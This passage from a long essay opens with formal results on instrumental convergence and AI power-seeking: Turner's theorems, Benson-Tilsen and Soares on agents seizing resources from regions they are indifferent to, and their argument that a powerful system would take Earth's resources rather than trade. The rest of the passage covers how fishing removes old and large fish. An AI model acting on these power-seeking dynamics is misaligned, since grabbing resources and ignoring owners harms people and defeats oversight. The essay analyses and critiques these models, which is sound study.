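Some resources, such as money, energy and computing power, are useful for almost any goal. People want them for the same reason, so an optimizer that gathers them may take things of high value to others, whatever its objective. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed this idea, known as instrumental convergence, in informal arguments about advanced AI. Several later papers contain relevant theorems.

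Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, model an agent that moves among a finite number of states and earns a reward in each. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward in the state, V* is the most reward the agent could collect starting from there, and γ is the weight it gives later rewards relative to earlier ones. The average is over possible reward functions, so a powerful state is a good starting point for many different goals. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. If the agent can either stay in the state or move permanently to one other, the state's power is 2/3, which is the average of the larger of two random numbers.

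Turner and colleagues proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions favour keeping more options open. Here "most" means that if any reward function's rewards are reassigned to the states in every possible way, at least half of the reassignments that favour one choice over the other favour the choice with more options. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, suppose the player can end by being eaten by a ghost, reaching a cherry or reaching an apple, and these outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Being eaten is best in two of the six possible orders, and surviving to reach a fruit is best in the other four.

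In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped the requirement that the agent act perfectly. Their result applies only to decision procedures that are *retargetable*, which roughly means that swapping the rewards of two outcomes can redirect the procedure from one to the other. They illustrate it with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game where the player must leave the first room to find most of the treasure. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never learned to leave the room, so changing its reward could not send it elsewhere. An algorithm that explores well can be redirected, and most rewards then lead it out of the room. Turner and Tadepalli expect this tendency to grow stronger as training methods improve, but they say it is no cause for concern if a system's aims match people's interests.

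These theorems concern the number of options an agent keeps, not which things are lost first. Turner and colleagues only "conjecture" the step from keeping options to taking things away from other people, and they write that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers others. The action that leads to more power also isn't always the best one. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a small environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first action is best for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions.

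*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) raises a deeper difficulty. Thorstad, a philosopher, imagines replacing the state in which an agent is shut down with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the environment, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going there. If real agents would go there, people could easily stop them from doing harm. If they would not, because the states in Dreamland are all much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to behaviour. Thorstad also objects that reassigning rewards reveals little about an agent whose rewards somebody chose. A person who values helping an old lady across the street and abhors robbing her could not easily have had the opposite values, even though swapping them is one possible reassignment.

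Turner and colleagues accept part of this, since they note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But their theorems also count mostly objectives that omit very little, which limits what they show about selective loss. An objective that omits a feature gives equal reward to any two states that differ only in that feature, and shuffling the rewards generally destroys this pattern. Turner and colleagues suggest that an optimal agent moving through a room would tend not to break a vase immediately, because a broken vase leaves it with fewer options. Amodei and colleagues expected their robot, which was rewarded for moving a box, to knock the vase over. The predictions are compatible because most of the shuffled objectives depend on the state of the vase, while the robot's reward does not.

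A model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, deals with omission directly. It divides the world into regions and lets the agent be indifferent to one of them, such as the region where people live. Let u be the best score the agent can reach without that region's resources, and u′ a higher score it could reach with them, after replacing whatever it spent on getting them. Then every optimal plan takes resources from the region. The same holds for an agent that cares slightly about the region, as long as

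u′ − u > Δ,

where Δ is the most that the region's condition can change the agent's score. A small concern for an omitted feature is therefore no protection if the feature contains enough of something useful, much as a small weight in the objective failed to save beauty in Neth's example.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares then describe a toy world made of bits, each of which the agent can burn for one unit of energy. If the agent has enough use for energy elsewhere, it burns all the bits in the region it is indifferent to, or all but one. This loss isn't selective, because every bit yields the same energy and the agent has no reason to burn the bits that people treasure first. Selective loss requires a further assumption, that the instances richest in useful resources are also the ones people value most. That is plausible for farmland, bank accounts and data centres, but not for wedding photographs,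 which are valuable to their owner and of little use for anything else.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a similarly mixed conclusion with fewer assumptions about the agent's environment. He compares situations by the range of outcomes an agent could bring about from each. If a situation adds possible outcomes without removing any, as extra money or energy might, an agent with randomly drawn goals will almost certainly choose it. But most real choices add some possibilities and remove others, and the options often can't be ranked by power without information about the agent's goals. Tarsney thinks the idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It adds little for a fishing crew or a tidying agent, because their objectives are known and we can examine directly what those objectives use up.

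### When the most valuable things survive

Which instances an optimizer removes also depends on what it loses by removing them. Suppose it gains g from removing an instance, loses c by doing so, and removes every instance for which g is greater than c. If c rises with value faster than g does, the instances it leaves are the valuable ones.

People often guard more valuable things more closely. A museum puts its best pieces behind thick glass, and a company lets fewer employees edit its payroll records than its shared scratch folder. In the example of the 100 fish, suppose removing each fish brings a gain of 4 and a cost equal to that fish's value. The optimizer removes every fish worth 1 or 3 and spares the ten worth 10. Mean value rises from 2.50 to 10, so the covariance is strongly negative, but total value still falls by 60 percent. A stock can therefore lose most of its value without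 selectively losing its best members. The protection also depends on the size of the gain. If the gain from each fish tripled to 12, the optimizer would take them all.

Ownership works in a similar way when owners can enforce it. An owner who demands at least what a feature is worth to them puts a price on something the optimizer would otherwise ignore, so the optimizer buys it only if it is worth more to the optimizer than to the owner. Some critics of the arguments about AI and power have suggested that advanced systems would trade with people for this reason. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent will trade only as long as trading brings in more than taking. Owners are protected only if they can make theft less profitable than trade, and a sufficiently powerful agent could ignore them.

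Distance protects some things as well. In the third row of the table of removal rates, the fishery takes only a tenth of the best fish, perhaps because they live on a rocky bottom that tears nets. How much this protects them depends on what limits the optimizer. A crew with 20 days at sea will skip the rocks if open water pays better, but an optimizer with no such limit would fish both places as long as each was profitable. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make this point about the suggestion that a powerful AI system would leave Earth alone because space offers more energy. They argue that it would do so only if taking Earth's resources used up more than it gained, which they find implausible, given that each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day.

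Finally, destroying some valuable things barely advances the objective. Deleting a 0.001 GB thesis frees almost no space, so an agent that deletes the largest files first would reach it last, and would probably stop before then. Such an agent would destroy small files only by accident, and accidents unrelated to value produce a covariance near zero.

Fish farms off the coast of Sicily aim to grow fish in cages. That objective ignores the barnacles, mussels and other animals on nearby hard surfaces, which feed on whatever drifts past, including the farms' waste. Sarà, Dong and Mangano (2026), in *Aquaculture and biodiversity‐ecosystem functioning*, used Fox and Kerr's version of the Price equation to compare these communities at two sites upstream of the cages with those at four sites downstream. They measured each species' contribution by its dry organic mass.

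Some upstream species were missing at every downstream site. If species had disappeared at random, the loss would have averaged between 4.1 and 12.1 grams per site. Sarà and colleagues calculated a correction for which species had gone. It was −1.9 and −1.2 grams at the two downstream sites nearer the cages, neither distinguishable from zero. At the two farther sites it was +3.6 and +3.5 grams, so the missing species there had contributed less than the average species. By this measure, the covariance was about zero at the two nearer sites and negative at the two farther ones. Total mass was higher at all four sites than upstream because new species arrived and many of the old ones grew better on the extra food.

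The 18 comparisons at each site are weaker evidence than 18 independent ones would be, because Sarà and colleagues paired the same six upstream plots with the same three downstream ones. Species with little mass are also more likely to be missing from a small sample by chance, which would make the lost species look unimportant. An average near zero can also hide a serious loss. At one of the two nearer sites, the missing species included *Chthamalus stellatus*, one of the two dominant barnacles upstream.

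## Does fishing remove the fish that matter most to the stock?

Fishing causes selective loss if fish that would have contributed more to the stock are more likely to be caught. Large and old fish disappear fastest in most of the stocks researchers have checked. It is harder to establish how much more these fish contribute than others, and the answer depends on whether we measure eggs, surviving young, or less obvious contributions such as knowledge of a migration route.

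### Why fishing takes large and old fish

Gear is part of the reason. A trawl keeps the fish that can't slip through its mesh, so a wider mesh shifts the catch towards larger fish. A gillnet, which hangs in the water like a curtain and snags fish by the gills, also has an upper size limit, because the largest fish are too thick to push their heads into the mesh. A fishery that used only gillnets might therefore spare its largest fish. *SwimmingIndividuals* (2026), a computer model of marine life, includes a mackerel fishery in which gillnets catch fish close to 750 mm long, while hook-and-line crews land fish of more than 1,000 mm. The model's developers chose these sizes, so the figures illustrate how gear differs but don't measure a real fleet.

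Many fisheries also have a minimum landing size, below which crews may not keep a fish. The limit is meant to let fish spawn before they are caught, and it directs fishing at adults. *Unintended evolutionary consequences of a minimum landing size regulations* (2026) compares the limits proposed for the Canary Islands with the lengths at which fish mature. For *Sparisoma cretense*, a parrotfish, the limit is 22 cm. Half of females are mature at 21.3 cm and half of males at 23.3 cm, so crews could legally keep the fish from about the size at which they start to spawn. In practice, though, the average fish in the islands' catch in the 2020s was shorter than the length at maturity for every species in the comparison.

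Crews sell fish by weight, but buyers may also pay more per kilogram for large fish. Norway's Institute of Marine Research reports in *Herring suffered collective memory loss and forgot about their spawning ground* that large, old herring have a higher market value, so crews target them more heavily. The Institute gives no figure for the premium, and evidence from one stock isn't enough to tell how common such premiums are.

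A premium for large fish matters a great deal when the quota is set in tonnes, as it is for these herring. Suppose a crew may land 1,000 tonnes, and large herring sell for 12 kroner per kilogram while small ones sell for 10. Filling the quota with large fish earns the crew 12 million kroner instead of 10 million. If both sizes sold for 10, size would matter only through the cost of catching and handling the fish. Gear and landing rules can make a fishery size-selective without a premium, but a premium gives the crew a reason to look for large fish.

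Buyers pay for a fish's weight, and perhaps its size. Nobody charges the crew for the eggs a female would have laid, for how she would have helped the stock survive bad years, or for anything other fish might have learned from her. Managers often overlook these losses too. According to the University of Washington's *Old fish few and far between under fishing pressure* (2017), catch limits often cap the total weight of a season's catch without considering the size or age of the fish.

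Old fish would become scarce even if fishing caught adults of every age at the same rate. A fish that lives longer has to avoid being caught more times, as the ecologist Lewis Barnett explained to Rosen in *The Old Fish and the Sea* (2017). Suppose that fishing removes a fifth of every age group each year from age 3 onwards, and that the supply of young fish stays the same. The stock would eventually have 20 percent fewer four-year-olds than an unfished stock, 67 percent fewer eight-year-olds, and 89 percent fewer thirteen-year-olds. Because the fishery takes the same share of every adult age group in any single year, the covariance between age and removal among adults is zero. A test that covered one season would therefore find no selective loss, even though ten seasons of the same fishing had removed most of the oldest fish.

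### How scarce old fish have become

Barnett, Branch and colleagues (2017), in *Old-Growth Fishes Become Scarce under Fishing*, measured this loss in 63 stocks from Alaska, three other parts of the United States, and northern Europe including Iceland. They used stock assessments, which are models that use catch records and surveys to estimate how many fish of each age are alive. The assessments covered 24 to 140 years. Barnett and colleagues compared each stock's latest age structure with the one at the start of its record, and with an estimate of what it would be if nobody had ever fished the stock.

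| Change in the oldest age class | Compared with start of record | Compared with unfished estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the stock fell significantly | 79% of stocks | 97% of stocks |
| Share fell by more than 90% | 32% | 41% |
| Number of old fish fell by more than 90% | 38% | 51% |
| Share rose significantly | 19% | 3% |

The share of old fish fell by an average of 72 percent. The row on numbers matters because a share can fall without the loss of any old fish if a large generation of young ones arrives. Old fish also became much rarer in absolute terms.

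Many records begin long after heavy fishing did, so the comparison with the start of the record probably understates the loss. It can also show a gain where managers have recently tightened the rules, as in Iceland. The comparison with the unfished estimate avoids that problem but depends on the natural death rate that each assessment assumes. Disease and pollution may have killed some of the missing fish. The evidence of loss was weakest in Alaska, where between one and five of the 17 stocks, depending on the comparison, showed no loss of old fish. The 63 stocks are not a random sample, since they come from rich countries with close management, and Barnett and colleagues expect larger losses elsewhere.

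Ancient fish remains offer a much longer baseline. In *Archaeological evidence across four millennia indicates recent erosion of Chinook salmon age*, Willmes, Cordoleani and colleagues (2025) counted the growth rings in the ear stones of 244 salmon from old village sites on California's Feather River and compared them with 1,176 modern fish from the same river and its main tributary. Salmon returning to spawn between 1770 and 1870 averaged 3.83 years old, compared with about 3.1 for modern ones. Five-year-olds made up between 5 and 15 percent of the fish in two of the three older periods and make up less than 1 percent now. Dams, hatcheries and ocean fishing all arrived after the older samples, and Willmes and colleagues can't separate their effects.

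### Egg output and body size

A large female's most obvious contribution to the stock is eggs. Most fisheries models assume that a female's egg output is proportional to her weight, so one 2-kg fish produces as many eggs as two 1-kg fish. If that were right, catching large females would reduce egg production no more, per kilogram caught, than catching small ones.

Barneche, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Fish reproductive-energy output increases disproportionately with body size*, tested the assumption with data on 342 species of marine fish. A count of eggs would not have been enough, because large females might lay more eggs but put less into each. Barneche and colleagues therefore estimated three relationships, allowing for the fact that related species tend to be similar. With M for the mother's weight and V for the volume of one egg, they are:

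number of eggs ∝ M^1.18

volume of one egg ∝ M^0.14

energy in one egg ∝ V^0.77

The total energy in a batch of eggs is the number of eggs times the energy in each, so the exponents combine as 1.18 + 0.14 × 0.77 ≈ 1.29 (95 percent interval 1.20 to 1.38). An exponent of 1 would mean that energy rises in proportion to the female's weight. With 1.29, a female twice as heavy puts about 2.45 times as much energy into a batch, or 22 percent more per kilogram of her own weight. She also produces about 13 percent more eggs per kilogram.

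Barneche and colleagues estimate that one 30 kg female Atlantic cod lays more eggs than about 28 females of 2 kg, although she weighs only as much as 15 of them. Her eggs are also larger, and her batch holds about 37 times as much energy as the batch of one small female. Per kilogram, the large cod therefore produces nearly twice as many eggs and about two and a half times as much egg energy.

Barneche and colleagues report that output rises faster than weight in 95 percent of the species, but they did not check all of those species directly. They had data on all three relationships for only nine species and filled gaps in the others' data with the average across all species. The number of eggs rose faster than weight in 79 percent of the 177 species with egg counts. The results also describe a single spawning, so comparing output over a year requires assuming that large females spawn at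 least as often as small ones, which Barneche and colleagues think is likely.

### Whether the extra eggs become extra fish

Extra energy in an egg benefits the stock only if it helps the young fish survive. Koenigbauer and Höök (2023), in *Increased offspring provisioning by large female fish and consequences for reproductive efficiency*, combined the results of many earlier studies and confirmed each step of the usual argument: larger females lay larger eggs, larger eggs produce larger young, and those young survive better. But a female has limited room for eggs, so making each one bigger means carrying fewer. The number of survivors from a millilitre of eggs is

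(1,000 / V) × S,

where V is the volume of an egg in cubic millimetres and S is the proportion of young that survive. An egg 2 mm across has a volume of about 4.2 mm³, so a millilitre holds about 239 of them. At 2.2 mm across, only 179 fit. Survival then has to rise by a third, say from 10 percent to 13.3 percent, just to break even.

In the ten studies with suitable data, survival usually didn't rise enough to make up for there being fewer large eggs per millilitre. Larger eggs yielded fewer survivors per millilitre in all ten studies up to eight days after hatching, but more in four of them by day 50. Most such experiments take place in laboratories or hatcheries, where young fish are less likely to starve or be eaten, so the extra food reserves in larger eggs may help more in the sea. Koenigbauer and Höök also had to assume that each study's daily death rate stayed constant, and some of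 the studies lasted only a few days.

The two sets of results are compatible. Koenigbauer and Höök compare survivors from equal volumes of eggs, while Barneche and colleagues found that large females carry a greater volume of eggs for their weight. If egg size made no difference to survival, large females would still lay more eggs per kilogram, but their advantage for a doubling of weight would shrink from 22 percent to 13 percent. The advantage would disappear only if their young survived less well than those of small females, which some studies have found for the oldest mothers.

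Pedigrees, which use DNA to match young fish in the wild to their parents, test the result more directly. Davis, Simmons and colleagues (2024) knew of only three large pedigrees, including their own, for fish that release eggs and sperm into the water and leave. Their study, *Demographic patterns of walleye (Sander vitreus) reproductive success in a Wisconsin population*, used DNA from 1,339 adults and 1,138 young in Escanaba Lake. The chance that a female had at least one offspring in the autumn samples rose from about 15 percent at a length of 360 mm to about 34 percent at 530 mm. Her age made no detectable difference. Yet females of each length, including the longer ones, contributed young roughly in proportion to their numbers.

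If weight grows with the cube of length, the 530 mm walleye weighs about 3.2 times as much as the 360 mm one, but her chance of success is only slightly more than twice as high. This suggests that larger females have no advantage per kilogram, but the estimate is too rough to settle the matter. Its 95 percent interval over that range of lengths runs from almost no advantage to nearly a sixfold rise in the odds. The year mattered more than the mother's size. In autumn 2018 the lake held about 7,400 young walleye, compared with 590 to 844 in the other three years, although the number of adults had changed little.

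Lavin, Jones and colleagues (2021) found a steeper advantage in coral grouper on the Great Barrier Reef, where reproductive success per fish rose rapidly with length (*Minimum size limits and the reproductive value of numerous, young, mature female fish*). Yet mature females under 38 cm, too small for crews to keep legally, produced 36 percent of the young that replenished the reefs. In James Cook University's *Both old and young fish sustain fisheries*, Lavin calls the big fish "super-productive" but rare.

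Female lake sturgeon may produce the most larvae at sizes below the largest. In *Individual‐based analyses reveal effects of behavioral and demographic variables*, Duong, Bence and colleagues (2023) matched larvae to parents in a Michigan river over seven years. For one spawning area, their best model predicts 2.8 sampled larvae from the smallest female, 5.3 from a female midway in size between the smallest and the largest, and 4.3 from the largest. They describe the evidence for any effect of size as moderately strong but not overwhelming.

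Davis and colleagues conclude that the three pedigrees challenge the view that stocks depend on their large females. Large females may contribute little in total only because they are rare, but fishing doesn't explain that rarity well in Escanaba Lake, where anglers have legally kept almost no walleye since 2003. Davis and colleagues attribute it to crowding, which slows growth. Lavin and colleagues also studied adults protected from fishing, in reserves. A stronger objection to Davis and colleagues' conclusion is that the pedigrees follow young fish only through their first weeks or months, and that many young have no identified mother, including more than half in the walleye study. None of the three studies compares females as far apart in size as a 2-kg and a 30-kg cod.

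Egg counts may also exaggerate the gap between large and small females because a fish's value to the stock includes all the eggs she would go on to lay, and a young female may grow large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small female lays 1 million eggs this year, and that her annual output rises by 1 million each year until it levels off at 10 million. Suppose also that 80 percent of adults survive each year. Including this year's eggs, a fish that already lays 10 million can expect to lay 50 million over the rest of her life, and the small one 22 million. The difference is tenfold this year but a little more than twofold over their remaining lives. If heavy fishing lowers survival to 60 percent, the totals fall to 25 million and 6 million, and the difference widens to about fourfold because few small females then live long enough to become large.

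Evidence from whole stocks is also mixed. Barnett and colleagues cite studies that link a stock's age structure to its egg production or to the number of young fish that join it, and others that predict little long-term effect. *Sustainability management of short-lived freshwater fish in human-altered ecosystems should focus on adult survival* reports simulations in which the number of eggs laid at each age contributed little to differences in population growth. Adult survival, and the number and survival of fish in the first breeding age class, contributed more.

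### What old fish contribute besides eggs

*Loss of Earth's old, wise, and large animals* (Kopf, Banks and colleagues, 2025) reviews what old animals contribute, from corals to elephants. Its most important point about fish, beyond egg output, is that adults that live through bad years can still spawn in a good one, which ecologists call a storage effect. This matters because most young fish die, and where sea conditions vary, a species may go a decade between successful broods.

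A long life makes a fish more likely to spawn in a good year. As a rough calculation, if one year in ten is good for spawning, a fish that spawns for three years has a 27 percent chance of meeting at least one good year, while a fish that spawns for 20 years has an 88 percent chance. Kopf and colleagues give the extreme example of the bigmouth buffalo, a North American freshwater fish that can live at least 125 years. In some stocks, most of the fish came from about 13 good years between 1894 and 1997, and more than 85 percent were at least 80 years old, so removing the old fish would leave very few.

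Age also changes what fish do. Older fish may spawn at different times or over longer seasons, so a stock with fish of many ages is less likely to release all its young when there is nothing for them to eat. Some fish change their diet as they age and become more dominant predators. In some species, experienced fish lead migrations or pass on the location of feeding and spawning grounds.

These benefits depend on the species. Many fish keep growing and lay more eggs as they age, while most old female mammals have fewer young but may help their relatives. Post-reproductive killer whales, for instance, often lead their groups to food when it is scarce. Kopf and colleagues hypothesize that short-lived fish suffer less from the loss of old adults because those species evolved to cope with high adult mortality. They did not aim to weigh the benefits of old age against its costs, and they acknowledge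 conflicting evidence on whether large females are generally important for replenishing fished stocks.

### The herring that stopped going to Møre

The best-documented case of lost knowledge in a fished stock is Norwegian spring-spawning herring, the world's largest herring population. For a century these fish had migrated to Møre, on Norway's west coast, to spawn. In 2021 they abruptly began to spawn off Lofoten, much closer to where they spend the winter. *Collective memory loss in herring results in 800 km shift in spawning grounds* (2025) reports that the spawning grounds moved about 800 km towards the pole.

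Aril Slotte and colleagues at the Institute of Marine Research examined data from 1988 to 2024, including catches, research cruises, biological samples and records of sea conditions. Between 2016 and 2023, the institute's researchers tagged 200,000 herring in the fish's wintering area off Troms, in the far north. Landing sites in Norway and Iceland recorded the tagged fish that crews brought in.

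Slotte's explanation is that crews overfished the stock from 2017 to 2022, concentrating on the older herring, while an unusually large generation that had hatched in 2016 was reaching maturity. Young herring are thought to learn the route by swimming with experienced spawners, and too few of those remained to lead so many newcomers. The tags showed that the surviving old fish kept going to Møre until the 2016 generation became the majority of spawners, after 2020. The old fish then followed the young ones to Lofoten, because leaving the school is more dangerous for a herring than spawning in the wrong place.

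According to the magazine Nautilus, computer models had already suggested that a migration breaks down when fishing removes a certain proportion of the older fish. As a hypothetical example of such a threshold, suppose a school keeps its old route only if at least 20 percent of its members know it. In a school of 100 experienced fish and 300 newcomers, 25 percent know the route. If crews catch 20 of the experienced fish, the share falls to 21 percent and the school keeps the route. If they catch another 10, the share falls to 19 percent and the school loses it. The school would also lose the route without any fishing if 600 newcomers arrived instead of 300, because only 14 percent of its members would then know it.

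This last possibility is the main difficulty in blaming the fishery. The loss of old fish coincided with the arrival of a huge young generation, and researchers have no second herring stock in which only one of these happened. With a single shift, they also have only one observation of where any threshold might lie.

Other causes are possible. *Escalating competition in changing seas* (2026) describes earlier moves by the same stock and relates them to climate and ocean conditions as well as fishing. The herring changed their wintering area after the population nearly collapsed in the late 1960s, and changed it again in the mid-2000s. Stock size may also matter, because herring tend to spawn over a wider area when they are numerous. *Multi-predatory feeding aggregations in the Norwegian Sea* (2026) gives an estimate of about 3.0 million tonnes for the stock in 2025, compared with a historical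 high of up to 16 million.

Slotte and colleagues ruled out weakness as the reason the herring stopped early. They simulated the energy that the journey requires and found that the fish had ample reserves to reach Møre. The tagged old fish also changed course when they became a minority, which fits the social explanation well. Lost leadership is therefore a plausible explanation for the shift, but the evidence can't show how many old herring the fishery would have had to spare to prevent it.

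Some of the harm is also only predicted. Slotte considers Møre the better spawning ground, so the stock may suffer in the long run. Herring larvae that hatch off Lofoten no longer drift past the cliffs at Røst, where seabirds have historically bred well when young herring were present. Slotte thinks another very large generation could bring the herring back to Møre.

### How strongly each value falls

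How selectively fishing reduces egg production depends on how common large females are. The cod estimate is that one 30-kg female lays as many eggs as 28 females of 2 kg. The table below applies this estimate to two invented stocks. In both, fishing removes 20 percent of the small females and 80 percent of the large ones.

| Small females | Large females | Fish removed | Weight removed | Egg output lost |
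|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 | 10 | 22% | 41% | 50% |
| 2,800 | 10 | 20% | 23% | 25% |

In the upper stock, egg output falls by 28 percentage points more than the number of fish. Of that gap, 19 points arise because large fish are heavier, and 9 because they lay more eggs per kilogram. In the lower stock, the same removal rates produce a gap of only 5 points, because small females lay most of the eggs. Fishing that targets large females therefore reliably removes the most productive individuals, but the effect on the stock's total egg output can be large or small. The effect on the number of surviving young is probably smaller than the effect on egg output, given the results from the pedigrees and from equal volumes of eggs.

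The protection that comes from having many ages in the stock falls much more steeply. Enough small fish can replace a large female's eggs, but young fish alone, however many, cannot restore the mix of ages that helps a stock survive a decade of failed broods. Barnett and colleagues found that the oldest age class had declined by more than 90 percent in about a third of stocks or more, which is a fairly direct measure of that loss. How much the loss harms a stock depends on how long the species lives and how often its broods fail.

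Knowledge of a route doesn't fit the covariance test well, because the test gives each fish a fixed value. If a threshold exists, an experienced herring's value depends on how many others are left, rising from almost nothing when there are plenty to a great deal when the school is close to forgetting the route. A crew couldn't tell the difference from the price, which is the same for the first old herring it lands as for the one whose loss makes the school forget.

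## Does selective fishing change the fish that grow back?

A stock that has lost its largest fish can return to its old numbers once fishing stops, because the survivors spawn. Whether the new fish grow as large as those caught depends partly on how much the survivors differed genetically from them.

Animal breeders predict the effect of choosing certain parents with the breeder's equation:

response = heritability × selection differential.

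The selection differential is the average of a trait among the animals that breed, minus its average in the whole group before selection. Heritability is the share of the variation in the trait, from 0 to 1, that comes from genetic differences parents pass on to their young. The response is the resulting change in the next generation's average.

Suppose the fish in a stock average 50 cm and the ones that survive to spawn average 48 cm, so the selection differential is −2 cm. With a heritability of 0.3, the response is 0.3 × (−2) = −0.6 cm, and offspring that grow up in the same conditions average 49.4 cm. The other 1.4 cm of the difference disappears in one generation because it came from conditions such as poor feeding grounds, which parents don't pass on. Five generations of the same selection would lower the average by 3 cm, to 47 cm.

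The covariance formula for selective loss gives exactly this selection differential when v is body length. If fishing stops, the differential and the response both fall to zero, so the stock stays at 47 cm unless something favours larger fish. If large fish left enough extra young to create a differential of +0.5 cm, the stock would gain 0.15 cm per generation and need 20 generations to regain the 3 cm it lost in five.

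The equation is only a rough guide for wild fish. *How fast is fisheries-induced evolution?* (Audzijonyte, Kuparinen and Fulton, 2013) uses it with a heritability of 0.3 but notes three limitations. The equation doesn't fully apply when parents and offspring breed side by side, an estimated selection differential can miss some of the selection that happens before breeding, and the right heritability is debated.

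Fishing can also favour small fish without targeting large ones. Suppose one type of fish matures at age 1 and lays 1,000 eggs a year, while another keeps growing until age 2 and then lays 2,000 a year. If 80 percent of fish survive each year, a one-year-old of the early type lays an average of 5,000 eggs over its life, and one of the late type lays 8,000. If fishing cuts survival to 40 percent at every age, the averages fall to about 1,700 and 1,300, which gives the early type the advantage. Early maturity usually means a smaller adult, because energy used to make eggs can't be used for growth.

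### The silverside experiment

David Conover and Stephan Munch tested the effect of selective removal on the Atlantic silverside, a small coastal fish with one generation a year. *The response of correlated traits following cessation of fishery-induced selection* (Salinas, Perez and colleagues, 2012) describes the design. The experiment began in 1998 with six populations from New York waters. When the fish were 190 days old, the researchers removed 90 percent of each population and bred the next generation from the rest. They kept the smallest tenth in two populations, the largest tenth in two, and a random tenth in two.

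At first, the tanks that lost their largest fish produced the biggest catch. After four generations, according to Scientific American's *Study Questions Wisdom of Harvesting Only the Largest Fish*, the tanks that lost their smallest fish produced twice the total weight of the tanks that lost their largest, and the average fish caught weighed twice as much. Young fish survived about equally well in all the tanks, so the lower catch came from slower growth rather than more deaths.

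The damage therefore extended to the objective itself. A crew paid by weight would have earned the most in the first season by taking the largest fish, but doing so would have reduced its later pay. The factor of two somewhat exaggerates the harm, though, because it compares a line bred for slow growth with one bred for fast growth.

The selection was also unusually strong. If lengths follow a bell curve, breeding only from the smallest tenth gives a selection differential of about 1.75 standard deviations. Real gear lets some large fish through and catches some small ones, so it produces a smaller differential for the same total catch. Other researchers later used the silverside results to estimate the effects of real fisheries. In *Darwinian fisheries science needs to consider realistic fishing pressures*, Hobday, Brown and colleagues (2008) called for such estimates to use the pressures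 fish actually face.

Later experiments gave mixed results. *Size selective harvesting alters biological traits of marine medaka* (Xi et al., 2023) reports that removing only 50 percent of each generation still reduced length and weight after four generations in the lines that lost their largest fish. But *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size* (2020) reports that wild-caught medaka evolved when researchers selected for large size but not when they selected for small size. A stock can therefore respond little to steady selection by a fishery if it has little heritable variation in that direction.

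### Zebrafish that do better under fishing

Uusi-Heikkilä, Whiteley and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary legacy of size-selective harvesting extends from genes to populations*, ran a similar experiment on zebrafish and measured more traits. They started with the offspring of about 1,500 wild fish from West Bengal and put about 450 in each of six tanks. They then removed 75 percent of the fish from every tank, taking the largest from two tanks, the smallest from two, and a random selection from the other two. They did this when half the fish in the randomly fished tanks had matured, and repeated it for five generations. By the fifth, the fish in the tanks that lost their largest fish had become so small that the team had to keep some bigger ones to make sure they produced offspring.

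The researchers then bred all the lines without selection, in identical conditions, for two to four generations before measuring them. This removed differences caused by the parents' health or the tank and left the inherited ones.

| Trait | Largest removed | Random removal | Smallest removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated maximum length | 27.4 mm | 29.2 mm | 29.5 mm |
| Length at maturity | 21.2 mm | 22.6 mm | 22.9 mm |
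| Age at maturity | 91 days | 94 days | 106 days |
| Eggs per female per day | 3.6 | 5.4 | 9.2 |
| Eggs per gram of female per day | 8.6 | 8.5 | 14.1 |

Removing the largest fish produced smaller adults that laid a third fewer eggs each than fish from the randomly fished line. The two lines matured at about the same age and laid about the same number of eggs per gram of body weight. Randomly removing three-quarters of the fish also favours early breeding, so some of the effect of fishing probably appears in both lines. The size of this shared effect is unknown because the experiment had no unfished line for comparison.

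Unlike the silversides, young zebrafish in the line that lost its largest members did not grow more slowly. Uusi-Heikkilä and colleagues think the experiments' designs explain much of the difference. In the silverside tanks, day length triggered maturity after the harvest, so fish could escape removal only by growing slowly. The zebrafish could also evolve to put more energy into eggs and less into later growth.

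The fish also changed genetically. The team examined 371 variable sites in the zebrafish genome and found 22 where the lines had diverged more than expected. At eight of these, both tanks of a treatment had shifted in the same direction, which would rarely happen by chance. Sadler, Sävilammi and colleagues later sequenced whole genomes from these lines in *Size‐selective harvesting drives genomic shifts in a harvested population* (2024) and found that each treatment formed its own genetic cluster. By most of their measures, all the lines had also lost genetic diversity, and the randomly fished line had lost as much as the others. Heavy fishing may therefore leave a stock less able to adapt to later changes even if it doesn't select for size.

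Uusi-Heikkilä and colleagues used a computer model to estimate how the evolved traits would affect a whole population. When the simulated fishery took large fish, the population with the downsized line's traits grew 40.5 percent faster per generation than one with the randomly fished line's traits. Without fishing, it grew 25.5 percent more slowly. The team then simulated 4,000 days of fishing, about 30 generations, followed by a ban. The downsized population declined least during the fishing but recovered most slowly afterwards, and it never returned to its original density. But the model didn't allow the fish to evolve back during the ban, so it probably overstates how long the disadvantage would last.

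The downsized fish had adapted to a fishery that kills large fish, and this made them less able to provide what people would want from the stock after the fishery closed.

### What comes back when selection stops

Conover's group continued the silverside experiment for another five generations, now removing fish at random. The difference in length between the downsized fish and the controls shrank from 12 mm to 6 mm. Conover told Scientific American that the evolutionary changes "are not permanent", but that reversing them is slow. From the rate of recovery, his team estimated that a full recovery would take about three times as many generations as the downsizing had.

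Salinas and colleagues measured several other traits in the eleventh generation, and not all of them had followed body size. Larval survival no longer differed between the lines. The gap in body length at hatching had narrowed from 6.8 percent to 3.2 percent, but eggs from the line that had lost its small fish were still 13 percent larger than eggs from the line that had lost its large ones. Differences in how much the fish ate and how many vertebrae they had showed no sign of shrinking.

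The breeder's equation suggests why. Once fish were removed at random, females with many eggs and hardy larvae contributed more fish to the next generation, which created a selection differential in favour of those traits. Probably nothing in the tanks favoured a particular number of vertebrae, so the number stayed where earlier selection had left it.

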